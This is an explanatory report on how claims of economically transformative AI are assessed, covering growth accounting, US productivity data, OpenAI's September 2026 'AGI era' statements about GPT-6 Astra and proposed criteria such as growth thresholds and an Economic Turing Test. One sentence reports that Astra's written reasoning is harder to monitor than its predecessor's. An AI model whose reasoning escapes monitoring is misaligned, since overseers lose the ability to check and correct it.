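# Deploying economically transformative AI systems: what the claim means and how it is assessed

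## Capability, deployment, adoption and economic effect

Economically transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose use changes an economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several AI developers say they are already deploying such systems or soon will. These claims are hard to check because the available evidence concerns different stages between a working system and a changed economy, and so can seem to conflict. For example, a system may pass a demanding professional test in a year when national productivity grows at its usual pace.

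This section distinguishes four stages. *Capability* is what a system can do under stated test conditions. *Deployment* means making the system available for use, inside the developer's own company or to customers. *Adoption* is how widely and intensively people and firms then use it. The *economic effect* is the change in output, prices, wages or employment that this use causes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes the first existence of a capability, its "operational deployment" in widely used products, and the onset of measurable change in society. Its middle stage combines availability and use. Separating them is useful because the developer decides whether to sell a system, but thousands of other firms decide whether to use it.

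### A tax-return system, stage by stage

Suppose a company builds an AI system to prepare income tax returns and tests it on 1,000 old returns for which accountants have already worked out the correct tax, and it gets 950 right. This result demonstrates capability on files like those in the test, which are complete and legible. The company doesn't yet know how well the system handles a client who has lost a form or forgotten to mention a second job. A score of 95% also doesn't mean that the system can do 95% of the work alone, because if nobody can tell in advance which 50 returns are wrong, somebody has to check all 1,000.

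A company with a system that can prepare tax returns may decide not to sell it, because running it could cost more than clients will pay for a return or because the law may require a named human preparer to sign. Sarma and colleagues say a developer might keep far more capable systems inside the company for some time, for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Companies also sometimes sell poor products, so a launch date is evidence of a commercial decision rather than of capability.

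Suppose the system does go on sale in March. Accounting firms are in the middle of the filing season, have already paid for this year's software and will not retrain staff before the autumn. A year later, a survey finds that 40% of firms use the system. Some use it for every return, while others have bought two licences and use them only occasionally. Adoption can be measured by the share of firms that use the system or by the share of returns it prepares, and the two can differ widely.

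Suppose a firm uses the system for every return. A return used to take four hours: one to get the documents from the client, two to fill in the return, and one to review and sign it. The system fills in the return in six minutes, twenty times faster than before, but the whole job still takes 2.1 hours, so the firm's output per hour rises by only about 90%. Getting the documents and reviewing the return have become *bottleneck tasks*, which AI does not speed up and which limit the output of the whole process. If the staff distrust the system and spend two hours on the review instead of one, the job takes 3.1 hours and the gain falls to about 29%.

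The effect an economist could later observe depends on how the firm uses the time it saves. The firm can take on more clients, which raises output. It can cut staff hours, or lower its fees to win business from competitors. It can also let its salaried accountants go home earlier, which may well not show up in payroll records. Even a large gain in one trade has only a small effect on the national economy. If tax preparation makes up a thousandth of the economy, doubling its output per hour gives a one-time increase in national output of at most 0.1 per cent.

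### How long the passage takes

The stages can be years apart, mostly because firms have to rearrange their work before a new tool makes them more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats productivity as a long-run measure because changes in the production process take time to implement, as its annual release *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) notes. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power.

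Whether AI will follow that pattern is in dispute. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons why it might move faster. Software reaches customers through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help to deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is the weaker evidence because it measures early adoption, whereas the long delay in the factories came after adoption had begun. The prospect of AI that assists its own deployment is a more serious challenge to the historical analogy. Unlike electric motors, a tax system that could also chase the client's documents and redesign the office routine would remove the bottlenecks that hold back the gain.

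These delays also explain some apparent disagreements among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

### AGI and transformative AI

*AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, gives the common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than its abilities, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, takes this definition from Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the long-run effects of AI.

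Definitions of AGI do not always separate capability from economic effect. OpenAI's Charter ties AGI to "economically valuable work", and METR lists definitions based on a level of profit or economic growth rather than ability. It is therefore worth asking whose definition a speaker is using.

Broad human-level ability and economic transformation do not guarantee each other. A laboratory could build a system with that ability and find it too expensive to run for more than a handful of customers. Narrower systems, none of them able to do everything an office worker does, could transform an economy if enough firms reorganised themselves around them. A developer that announces AGI in the ordinary sense is making a claim about capability, for which a test is the right kind of evidence. A claim that AI has transformed the economy needs evidence of economic effects.

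### The basic economic measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. *Real* GDP removes the effect of price changes, so its growth measures how much more the economy produces. GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a family replaces its accountant with a free tax chatbot, it may be better off, but GDP no longer includes the accountant's fee.

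*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. Better technology raises it, but so do new equipment, better management and fuller use of existing capacity, and BLS warns that the measure reflects their combined effect. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) removes one large influence, the amount of capital used. BLS calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of labour and capital combined, so TFP growth is the output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In the tax firm, if fees hold steady while paid hours fall, income moves from the accountants to the firm's owners and the software company, and the labour share drops even though output has not changed.

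Economists connect output with its sources through growth accounting:

**output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)**

In symbols, *g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>A</sub> + *α g*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *α*) *g*<sub>L</sub>, where *Y* is output, *A* is TFP, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *α* is capital's share of total costs. Using these shares as weights assumes that each input earns roughly what it adds to production. If capital accounts for 40% of costs, 1% more capital should yield about 0.4% more output.

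In a hypothetical economy, capital's share of income is 0.4, capital grows by 3%, labour by 1% and output by 2.8%. Capital contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The remainder, 2.8 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.0, is TFP growth. Because statisticians calculate TFP by subtraction rather than observing it directly, it includes any error in measuring output, capital or hours worked. Labour productivity grows by 2.8 − 1 = 1.8%, with 1.0 point coming from TFP and 0.8 from workers having more capital to work with.

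If firms in this economy build data centres so fast that capital grows by 5% instead of 3%, output growth rises by 0.8 points to 3.6%, while TFP growth stays at 1.0%. A building boom can therefore lift growth before anyone has found a productive use for the new machines. If TFP growth doubled instead, output growth would rise to 3.8%, and the economy would be getting more from the labour and capital it already had. Growth accounting distinguishes these two cases, which look similar in GDP figures.

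The actual figures for 2025 fit the same pattern. BLS found that output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6%, capital input by 2.7%, and labour input, which reflects workers' skills as well as their hours, by 1.1%. TFP grew by 0.8%. With a weight of 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on labour, the two inputs account for about 1.7 points of output growth. That leaves about 0.9 points, which differs from the reported TFP growth only because of rounding.

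### Normal rates of growth

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, estimates potential GDP, the highest output that the economy can sustain, from the same ingredients of labour, capital and TFP (CBO, 2025). In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), CBO projects that real GDP will grow by 2.2% in 2026 and then by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. At 1.8%, an economy takes about 39 years to double. CBO (2026) expects potential GDP to grow more slowly after 2030 because productivity growth weakens, whereas in a take-off growth would speed up.

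These projections already include some effect from AI, because CBO assumes that productivity will grow slightly faster as more firms adopt generative AI. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the boost at 0.1 percentage point over 2026–36. The long averages from BLS are a better choice for a baseline that mostly predates generative AI.

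| US measure | Period | Average growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP (projection) | 2027–36 | 1.8% | CBO |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | 2007–19 | 1.5% | BLS |
| TFP, private nonfarm business | 1987–2025 | 0.9% | BLS |
| TFP, private nonfarm business | 2007–19 | 0.6% | BLS |
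| TFP, private nonfarm business | 2019–25 | 1.0% | BLS |

More recent data are close to these averages. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), reporting the November 2026 BLS release, labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. The labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter, its lowest level since the series began in 1947. The productivity series covers the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of GDP. It excludes government, non-profit institutions and households, so a gain in a state school or a charity hospital would not appear in it.

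Productivity growth over short periods is a poor guide to AI's economic effect. TFP growth was 3.9% in 2021 and −1.1% in 2022, according to BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The 3.6% rise in labour productivity in the third quarter of 2026 is an annualised rate, meaning the growth that a full year at that pace would bring; productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Official figures also change after publication. BLS first estimated labour productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1% three months later. BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate of TFP growth for a whole year by 0.2 percentage points, twice the boost that CBO expects from AI. An effect as small as the one CBO expects could therefore go undetected in the statistics for years, though a doubling of the growth rate that lasted several years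 would be visible.

### Which evidence observes which stage

Researchers study each stage with different instruments. The tax system shows what each would pick up.

| Evidence | What it would record about the tax system | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on samples of paid work | The share of returns that it completes correctly | Capability |
| Developers' announcements | Who can buy it, and from what date | Deployment |
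| Usage logs, business surveys, revenue | How many firms pay for it and how many returns pass through it | Adoption |
| Workplace trials and firm records | Hours per return in offices with and without it | Economic effect inside firms that adopt it |
| National statistics | Output per hour, employment and prices across the economy | Economic effect |
| Financial markets | The share prices of accounting firms | Investors' expectations of a later effect |

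Revenue measures adoption rather than economic effect, because customers may gain more or less than they pay. Share prices can move before any firm has bought the system. Economists use models to calculate what effect would follow from an assumed capability and speed of adoption, so the results are not observations of any stage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a longer list of indicators, from AI's electricity consumption to income gaps between countries, and they do not expect any one of them to have a sharp threshold at which AI becomes transformative.

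## What developers mean when they say such systems are here

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. What they are claiming depends on what they mean by AGI, and OpenAI has had a published definition since 2018.

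### OpenAI's definition, term by term

In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition depends on how well a system can do the work, so a system could qualify even if nobody bought it and the economy didn't change. In the same document, OpenAI expects AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI exists. Nearly every term in the definition is open to interpretation.

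OpenAI doesn't say how much autonomy makes a system "highly autonomous". The term could cover a system that needs no help at all, or one that works alone for a day and then hands over a draft for approval. The Indian newspaper Business Standard splits the definition into breadth and autonomy, and judges that Astra moves further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Yet businesses can set Astra to require a person's approval before it takes a consequential action, according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for business customers. A cautious buyer might want those approvals even for a system that could manage without them, so they don't prove that Astra lacks autonomy. But many customers will use it under supervision as a result, and at the tax firm described earlier, the time spent on review limited the gain.

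The word "humans" is just as loose. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI means, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools and memory. Her questions apply equally to the Charter. The average adult can't prepare a company's tax return, so a system that does it better than the average adult may be useless to an accounting firm.

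It is also unclear what counts as outperforming a person, since a system can be faster without being better or cheaper. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Ben Goertzel, who helped pioneer the idea of AGI, says Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Doing the same work in less time is a real improvement for a firm that pays by the hour, but it is much weaker as evidence of greater intelligence.

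Whether a system does "most" work depends on how work is measured. In an economy where 40 office workers earn $90,000 a year each and 60 workers in building, care and catering earn $40,000 each, a system that outperformed only the office workers would cover 40% of workers but 60% of wages ($3.6 million out of $6 million). It would meet the Charter definition if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by headcount. Counting tasks instead of jobs adds a further problem, because two systems could both do most of the work and have very different economic effects. A system that handled 60% of the tasks in every job would leave bottleneck tasks in all of them, while one that handled every task in 60% of jobs would leave none in those jobs.

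Physical work matters a good deal in this example, and the Charter's wording doesn't exclude it. Under a literal reading, a system that can't lay bricks or lift a patient has to compensate by doing more of the other kinds of work. OpenAI's sales pitch for Astra covers only computer work. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the company's announcement to developers, says, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Even if that were true without exception, Astra would satisfy the Charter only if most economically valuable work happens on computers.

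Johnson also objects to "economically valuable", which she calls a value judgement because what counts depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Parents, for example, earn nothing for care that a nursery would charge for. The value of a task can also fall once AI can do it. If software can prepare a tax return for almost nothing, competition pushes the fee down and tax preparation makes up a smaller share of the value of all work, while tasks that people still do better keep their price. A test that weights tasks by their current value could therefore get harder to pass as AI takes over more of them, unless the tester uses wages from a fixed year.

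The definition sets no limit on cost either. A system that outperformed an accountant but cost ten times as much would qualify, though few firms would buy it. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $4 and $20 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra uses fewer tokens, but it costs about 75% more per task on general intelligence evaluations, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

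Two people could therefore accept the Charter definition, agree on every fact about Astra, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

Brockman's other remarks were more hedged than his closing line. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". He left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, but said "I think we're there", a remark that *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) relays from the Washington Post. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied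 that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. He instead described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

"AGI has arrived," Huang wrote on X on 6 September, crediting Astra. He added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived, according to Business Standard. If he was right then, Astra can't have been the model that achieved it. Between the two announcements, he also dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according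 to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

Brockman reshared Huang's post and wrote that people were "moving into the AGI era", whether one saw it as "this model, the last one, or the next one", Business Today reported. "Moving into" is weaker than "arrived", and Brockman gave no date for the milestone, since he left open which of three successive models it was.

OpenAI as a company made no such announcement. Business Standard observed that the launch materials contain no formal claim to have reached AGI. The main text of the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, consists of test results, customers' praise, safety findings and prices, and it uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks (standard tests) such as ARC-AGI-3. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's official X account didn't use the term either. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in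 which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The September claim was the personal opinion of OpenAI's president, which a supplier then repeated in stronger terms. OpenAI has not published a finding that Astra meets the Charter definition.

### The "AGI Deployment" organisation

OpenAI had applied the term to part of its business months earlier. *OpenAI Renames Product Org to 'AGI Deployment'* (Smith, 2026) reported the change on 24 March, but it is weak evidence by itself because the site labels it as AI-generated and it relies on a social media post. The job title of the person in charge is better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, which draws on an internal memo, reports that Fidji Simo, until recently OpenAI's chief executive of applications, became its head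 of AGI deployment. She stepped back from the post in July, and Fortune (2026) gives her title as "CEO of AGI deployment".

The department's name is weak evidence of what any product could do. OpenAI adopted it more than five months before Astra's release, and a department can prepare to deploy something that doesn't exist yet. But the name shows that OpenAI's managers were willing to apply the word AGI to ordinary commercial work, including selling ChatGPT, without first declaring that they had built AGI. Brockman took over the product organisation when Simo went on medical leave, and about five months later he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

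### Amodei's "powerful AI" and Altman's doubts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs in many copies, and can work alone on tasks that take people days or weeks. This definition settles some of what OpenAI's Charter leaves open, because it compares AI with the best specialists and measures autonomy by how long the tasks take people. It also sets a higher bar, since a system could outperform ordinary staff in most jobs and still fall well short of a Nobel laureate.

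Amodei's phrase describes an ability, but most of its appeal comes from the scientific breakthroughs he expects such a system to make. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, cites the phrase as an example of the "sublime imagery" that AI firms use. Its essay treats AGI largely as a marketing term.

Brockman announced an era named after AGI, a term that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent two years playing down. In January 2025 Altman called it "a very sloppy term" and pointed instead to OpenAI's five levels of progress, any of which, he said, some people would call AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. That August he said AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). By September 2026 he was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. The OpenAI principles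 that Altman published in 2026 also put less weight on AGI than the company's Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

In his most useful remark, Altman separates what AI can do from the effect it has. He guessed that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less", Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*.

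### Sorting the statements

Set side by side, the statements call for quite different evidence.

| Statement | What it asserts | What evidence would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | An ability, undefined | None until he gives a definition |
| Brockman: "I think we're there" | An ability, as a personal opinion | Tests against a stated definition |
| OpenAI: Astra can do anything that a person can do on a computer | An ability | Tests on a wide sample of computer work |
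| OpenAI: Astra is available in ChatGPT Work, in its coding tool Codex and to developers | A product on offer | A purchase |
| OpenAI: its engineers used Astra to find the cause of slow Codex sessions, and cut the delay 25-fold in a test environment | An effect observed, on one problem in one company | The engineers' records |
| OpenAI: businesses can put Astra to work "from day one" | An effect predicted | Records from firms that adopt it |
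| Amodei: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | An ability predicted, with large effects to follow | Tests once such a system exists, then data on its effects |
| Altman: AGI "will matter much less" | An effect predicted | Economic data from after its arrival |

The only observed effect in the table is an improvement to one piece of software inside OpenAI. Nobody quoted here claims to have measured a change in national output, prices, wages or employment.

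OpenAI's promise of results from day one is the claim with the most bearing on the economy. OpenAI argues that most AI systems require a business to prepare its data, redesign its workflows and build custom integrations before it sees any benefit, and that Astra avoids this by working through the applications staff already use. If so, firms adopting it could skip much of the slow reorganisation that delayed the gains from electric power in factories. But OpenAI's evidence so far is a handful of examples from the first days of the rollout, such as customers who used Astra to spot discrepancies in financial statements or to make presentations that better matched their brand. The examples don't include how long the same work took before, or how much checking it needed afterwards. Astra is also off by default for large organisations, so an administrator must enable it before staff can use it.

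### Objections, and the reply that there was never going to be a moment

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" in what looked like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus offered a ten-point definition of AGI and said that Astra meets only one or two points, according to Business Today. He also called Astra "pretty impressive" and accepted that it might be a genuine advance, in a post that a forum user quotes in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*.

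The consultancy Forrester thinks Marcus sets the bar too high. His ten points come from a bet, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and several describe superintelligence, meaning ability beyond any human's. That may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, which nobody can check because he gave no definition. Forrester also thought Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

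Forrester nonetheless agrees that AGI is here, on a definition it published in August 2025. The definition requires software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. In the first of its four stages, however, the software need only be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Such a system is neither highly autonomous nor able to do most kinds of work, so Forrester's AGI could arrive years before the Charter's. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down in advance. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

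Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a strong objection if AGI means a system that matches people at everything. It is weaker against the Charter's definition, because a system could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform accountants at accounting. Such failures would matter economically if they also occurred unpredictably in paid work.

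Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the word "general" covers so much. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman cited most prominently, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, despite the very high score.

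Developers reply that nobody should have expected a clear moment of arrival. Brockman's phrase "gray, fuzzy thing" expresses this view, as does his indifference to which model gets the credit. Altman has gone further and suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. They are probably right that there is no clear moment of arrival, because AI systems improve at different tasks at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise expect no sharp threshold in the economic indicators.

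But a gradual change can still be measured, even if nobody can say exactly when it happened. A developer could state which work its system does better than which people, at what cost and with how much supervision, without using the word AGI. Brockman's formula also protects him from being wrong, because if Astra disappoints, he can name the next model as the start of the era instead.

### What a self-report can establish

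Developers know a great deal about their systems that outsiders don't. OpenAI's staff used Astra for weeks before its release and tested it without the safeguards that customers get. Their reports on its abilities therefore deserve some weight, especially when they are unfavorable, since a company would not invent bad news to sell a product. For instance, OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

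They also have a great deal to gain. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web. It has yet to book the sales of the 400,000 chips in Huang's post. OpenAI is preparing to sell its shares to the public. Some critics told Fortune (2026) that technology companies like the term AGI because it is ill-defined, which makes progress towards it easy to claim.

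However, an AI company's denial that it has built AGI can be as self-interested as a claim that it has. When Altman was backing away from the term in 2025, a formal declaration of AGI would still have restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2025) interpreted his retreat in that context.

How far to trust a self-report therefore depends on what it claims. If OpenAI says that a product is on sale, the claim needs little further evidence, because any customer can check it in minutes. A reported test score shows that the developer got that result under conditions it chose, and even then the figure can change. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods) from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back. A developer is well placed to observe effects within its own offices, but it also decides which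 of them to publicise.

OpenAI's advantage mostly disappears outside those offices. It may know how often an accounting firm uses Astra, but it can't see how long an accountant then spends checking the tax return.

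## Criteria proposed for recognising the transition

Economists, AI researchers and executives have proposed at least a dozen criteria for recognising when "the AGI era" has begun. Some are met when economic growth speeds up, and some when employers would rather hire an AI system than a person. Others depend only on how the system's abilities compare with people's. A few critics think no threshold is worth watching for.

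A useful criterion must rest on something people can observe and must signal the transition while there is still time to act. Events unrelated to AI should not trigger it, it should not miss a real transition, and a company with a financial stake should not be able to meet it only on paper. None of the proposed criteria meets all five requirements.

### Growth

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions began as a way of choosing priorities for a charitable foundation. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) asked whether AI could matter as much as the most significant developments in history. The main strength of his definition is that it leaves open how AI might do so. A system that sped up research in a few important sciences could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities.

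Whether a change is "comparable" is a matter of judgement, and readers tend to underestimate how large it must be. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people misunderstood its definition, partly because they usually hear "fourth industrial revolution" used for something much smaller. To show the scale it had in mind, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars.

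Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in several ways. AI could, unaided, do all the work that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. AI-based surveillance or weapons could also drive the transition themselves. Or AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. This last test measures labour substitution rather than growth. Because the year is fixed, a task keeps its 2016 weight even after AI makes it cheap, which solves a problem with OpenAI's Charter definition. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

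*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels instead of a single threshold, all involving change that no motivated group could in practice reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a widespread rise in productivity would be a key indicator of it. "Radically transformative" AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for a higher bar than the paper's middle level, so a speaker who promises "transformative AI" may mean only change on the scale of electricity.

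Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level is useful because it can include technologies that don't speed up economic growth. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that GDP kept growing at a steady 2% through the introduction of electricity, computers and the internet, so a test based on faster growth would have missed all three. But the levels have no numerical thresholds and classify AI by its *potential* to cause change, so a developer could claim the label before anything had happened and nobody could prove the claim wrong.

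Other writers give numbers. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often take transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, and they name Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth among the work that developed the concept. If the world economy now grows at about 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration means 30%, and output would double in under three years. Growth that fast would be easy to distinguish from an ordinary boom. But the threshold would exclude some very large changes. A decade of 15% growth, for example, would quadruple the world's output without reaching it.

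The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a lower threshold for transformative AI, TFP growth of three to five times the historical average, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Economics of Transformative AI (2025)*, a third-party summary of a book they edited. In the United States, where TFP has grown by 0.9% a year since 1987, that means 2.7% to 4.5% a year. Their paper *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* lists economic growth first among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists.

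The effect on output would be larger, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, setting *g*<sub>K</sub> equal to *g*<sub>Y</sub> in the growth-accounting equation gives:

***g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − *α*) + *g*<sub>L</sub>**

With a capital share of 0.4 and labour growing by 0.5% a year, TFP growth of 0.9% produces output growth of 2.0%. Output growth rises to 5.0% if TFP growth triples and to 8.0% if TFP growth increases fivefold.

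A rush to build data centres might push GDP growth past a threshold, but it can't do the same for growth in total factor productivity (TFP). An unusual year can, however. US TFP grew at more than four times its long-run average in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, then fell in 2022. A TFP threshold therefore needs a minimum duration to rule out such episodes, though each added year delays recognition of the transition.

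The same economists have also used the term to describe what AI can do. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that something like Amodei's "country of geniuses" existed. It is uncertain whether that ability would triple TFP growth. One contributor, Ben Jones, argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

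The best-known round figure is 10% growth, which comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in Patel's podcast interview *Satya Nadella* (2025). Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." Moments earlier he had mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world, so the figure is less precise than people who quote it tend to suggest. His reasoning is stronger than the figure itself. If AI is as useful as its makers claim, the gains should appear among the businesses that use it, and a technology company can't produce those gains just by building more computers.

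The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. Nadella's benchmark is 10%, which he described as the kind of growth the industrial revolution brought. Anyone applying it at the time would have failed to recognise the industrial revolution.

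Growth is the hardest of these measures to fake, because government statisticians compile the figures, not AI developers. It is incomplete because GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services, as Coyle and Poquiz argue in Agrawal and colleagues' volume. The more serious weakness is that growth figures can lag behind the transition. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened. If AI follows the same course, a growth test could confirm the transition long after governments had lost the chance to shape it. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed looking for earlier signs in the national accounts, such as a rising share of income going to capital.

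An interested party can choose a threshold that suits it, even though it can't change the growth rate. Nadella may well have believed what he said, but a benchmark that the world economy was far from meeting also suited Microsoft, which at the time stood to lose under its contract with OpenAI if AGI were declared.

### Labour substitution

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe in *Pathways to AGI*. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. An AI system passes Mann's test for a job if it does the job for an employer who doesn't know it is an AI, and the employer decides to hire it. Mann thinks transformative AI arrives when a system can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay.

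Weighting by pay favours AI that does office work. In the earlier example, where office jobs account for 60% of all pay, an AI system that passed the test for jobs making up five sixths of office pay would reach Mann's threshold without doing any manual or care work.

One strength of Mann's test is that employers care about reliability, tone and price as well as accuracy, and have a reason to judge them honestly because they are spending their own money. The test could also signal the transition years before economic growth does, since a few hundred trial hires would reveal a preference that thousands of firms had not yet acted on.

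The test would be difficult to run. An employer would soon become suspicious of a new recruit who wrote a 40-page report in three minutes, and a robot couldn't pass as a human bricklayer. The result also depends heavily on price. Some employers would accept a worse customer-service agent at a tenth of the wage, which would count as a pass even though the AI didn't outperform anybody. Developers set the price, so they could easily influence the result. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think the industry is arguably already charging low prices to expand quickly. In a fair test, developers would therefore have to charge what the system costs to run.

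Mann's test could also miss a transition. An AI system might take over half the tasks in every job in the country without replacing any employee, or design better batteries without holding an ordinary job. Karnofsky's detailed definition would cover the batteries if they drove a large enough transition.

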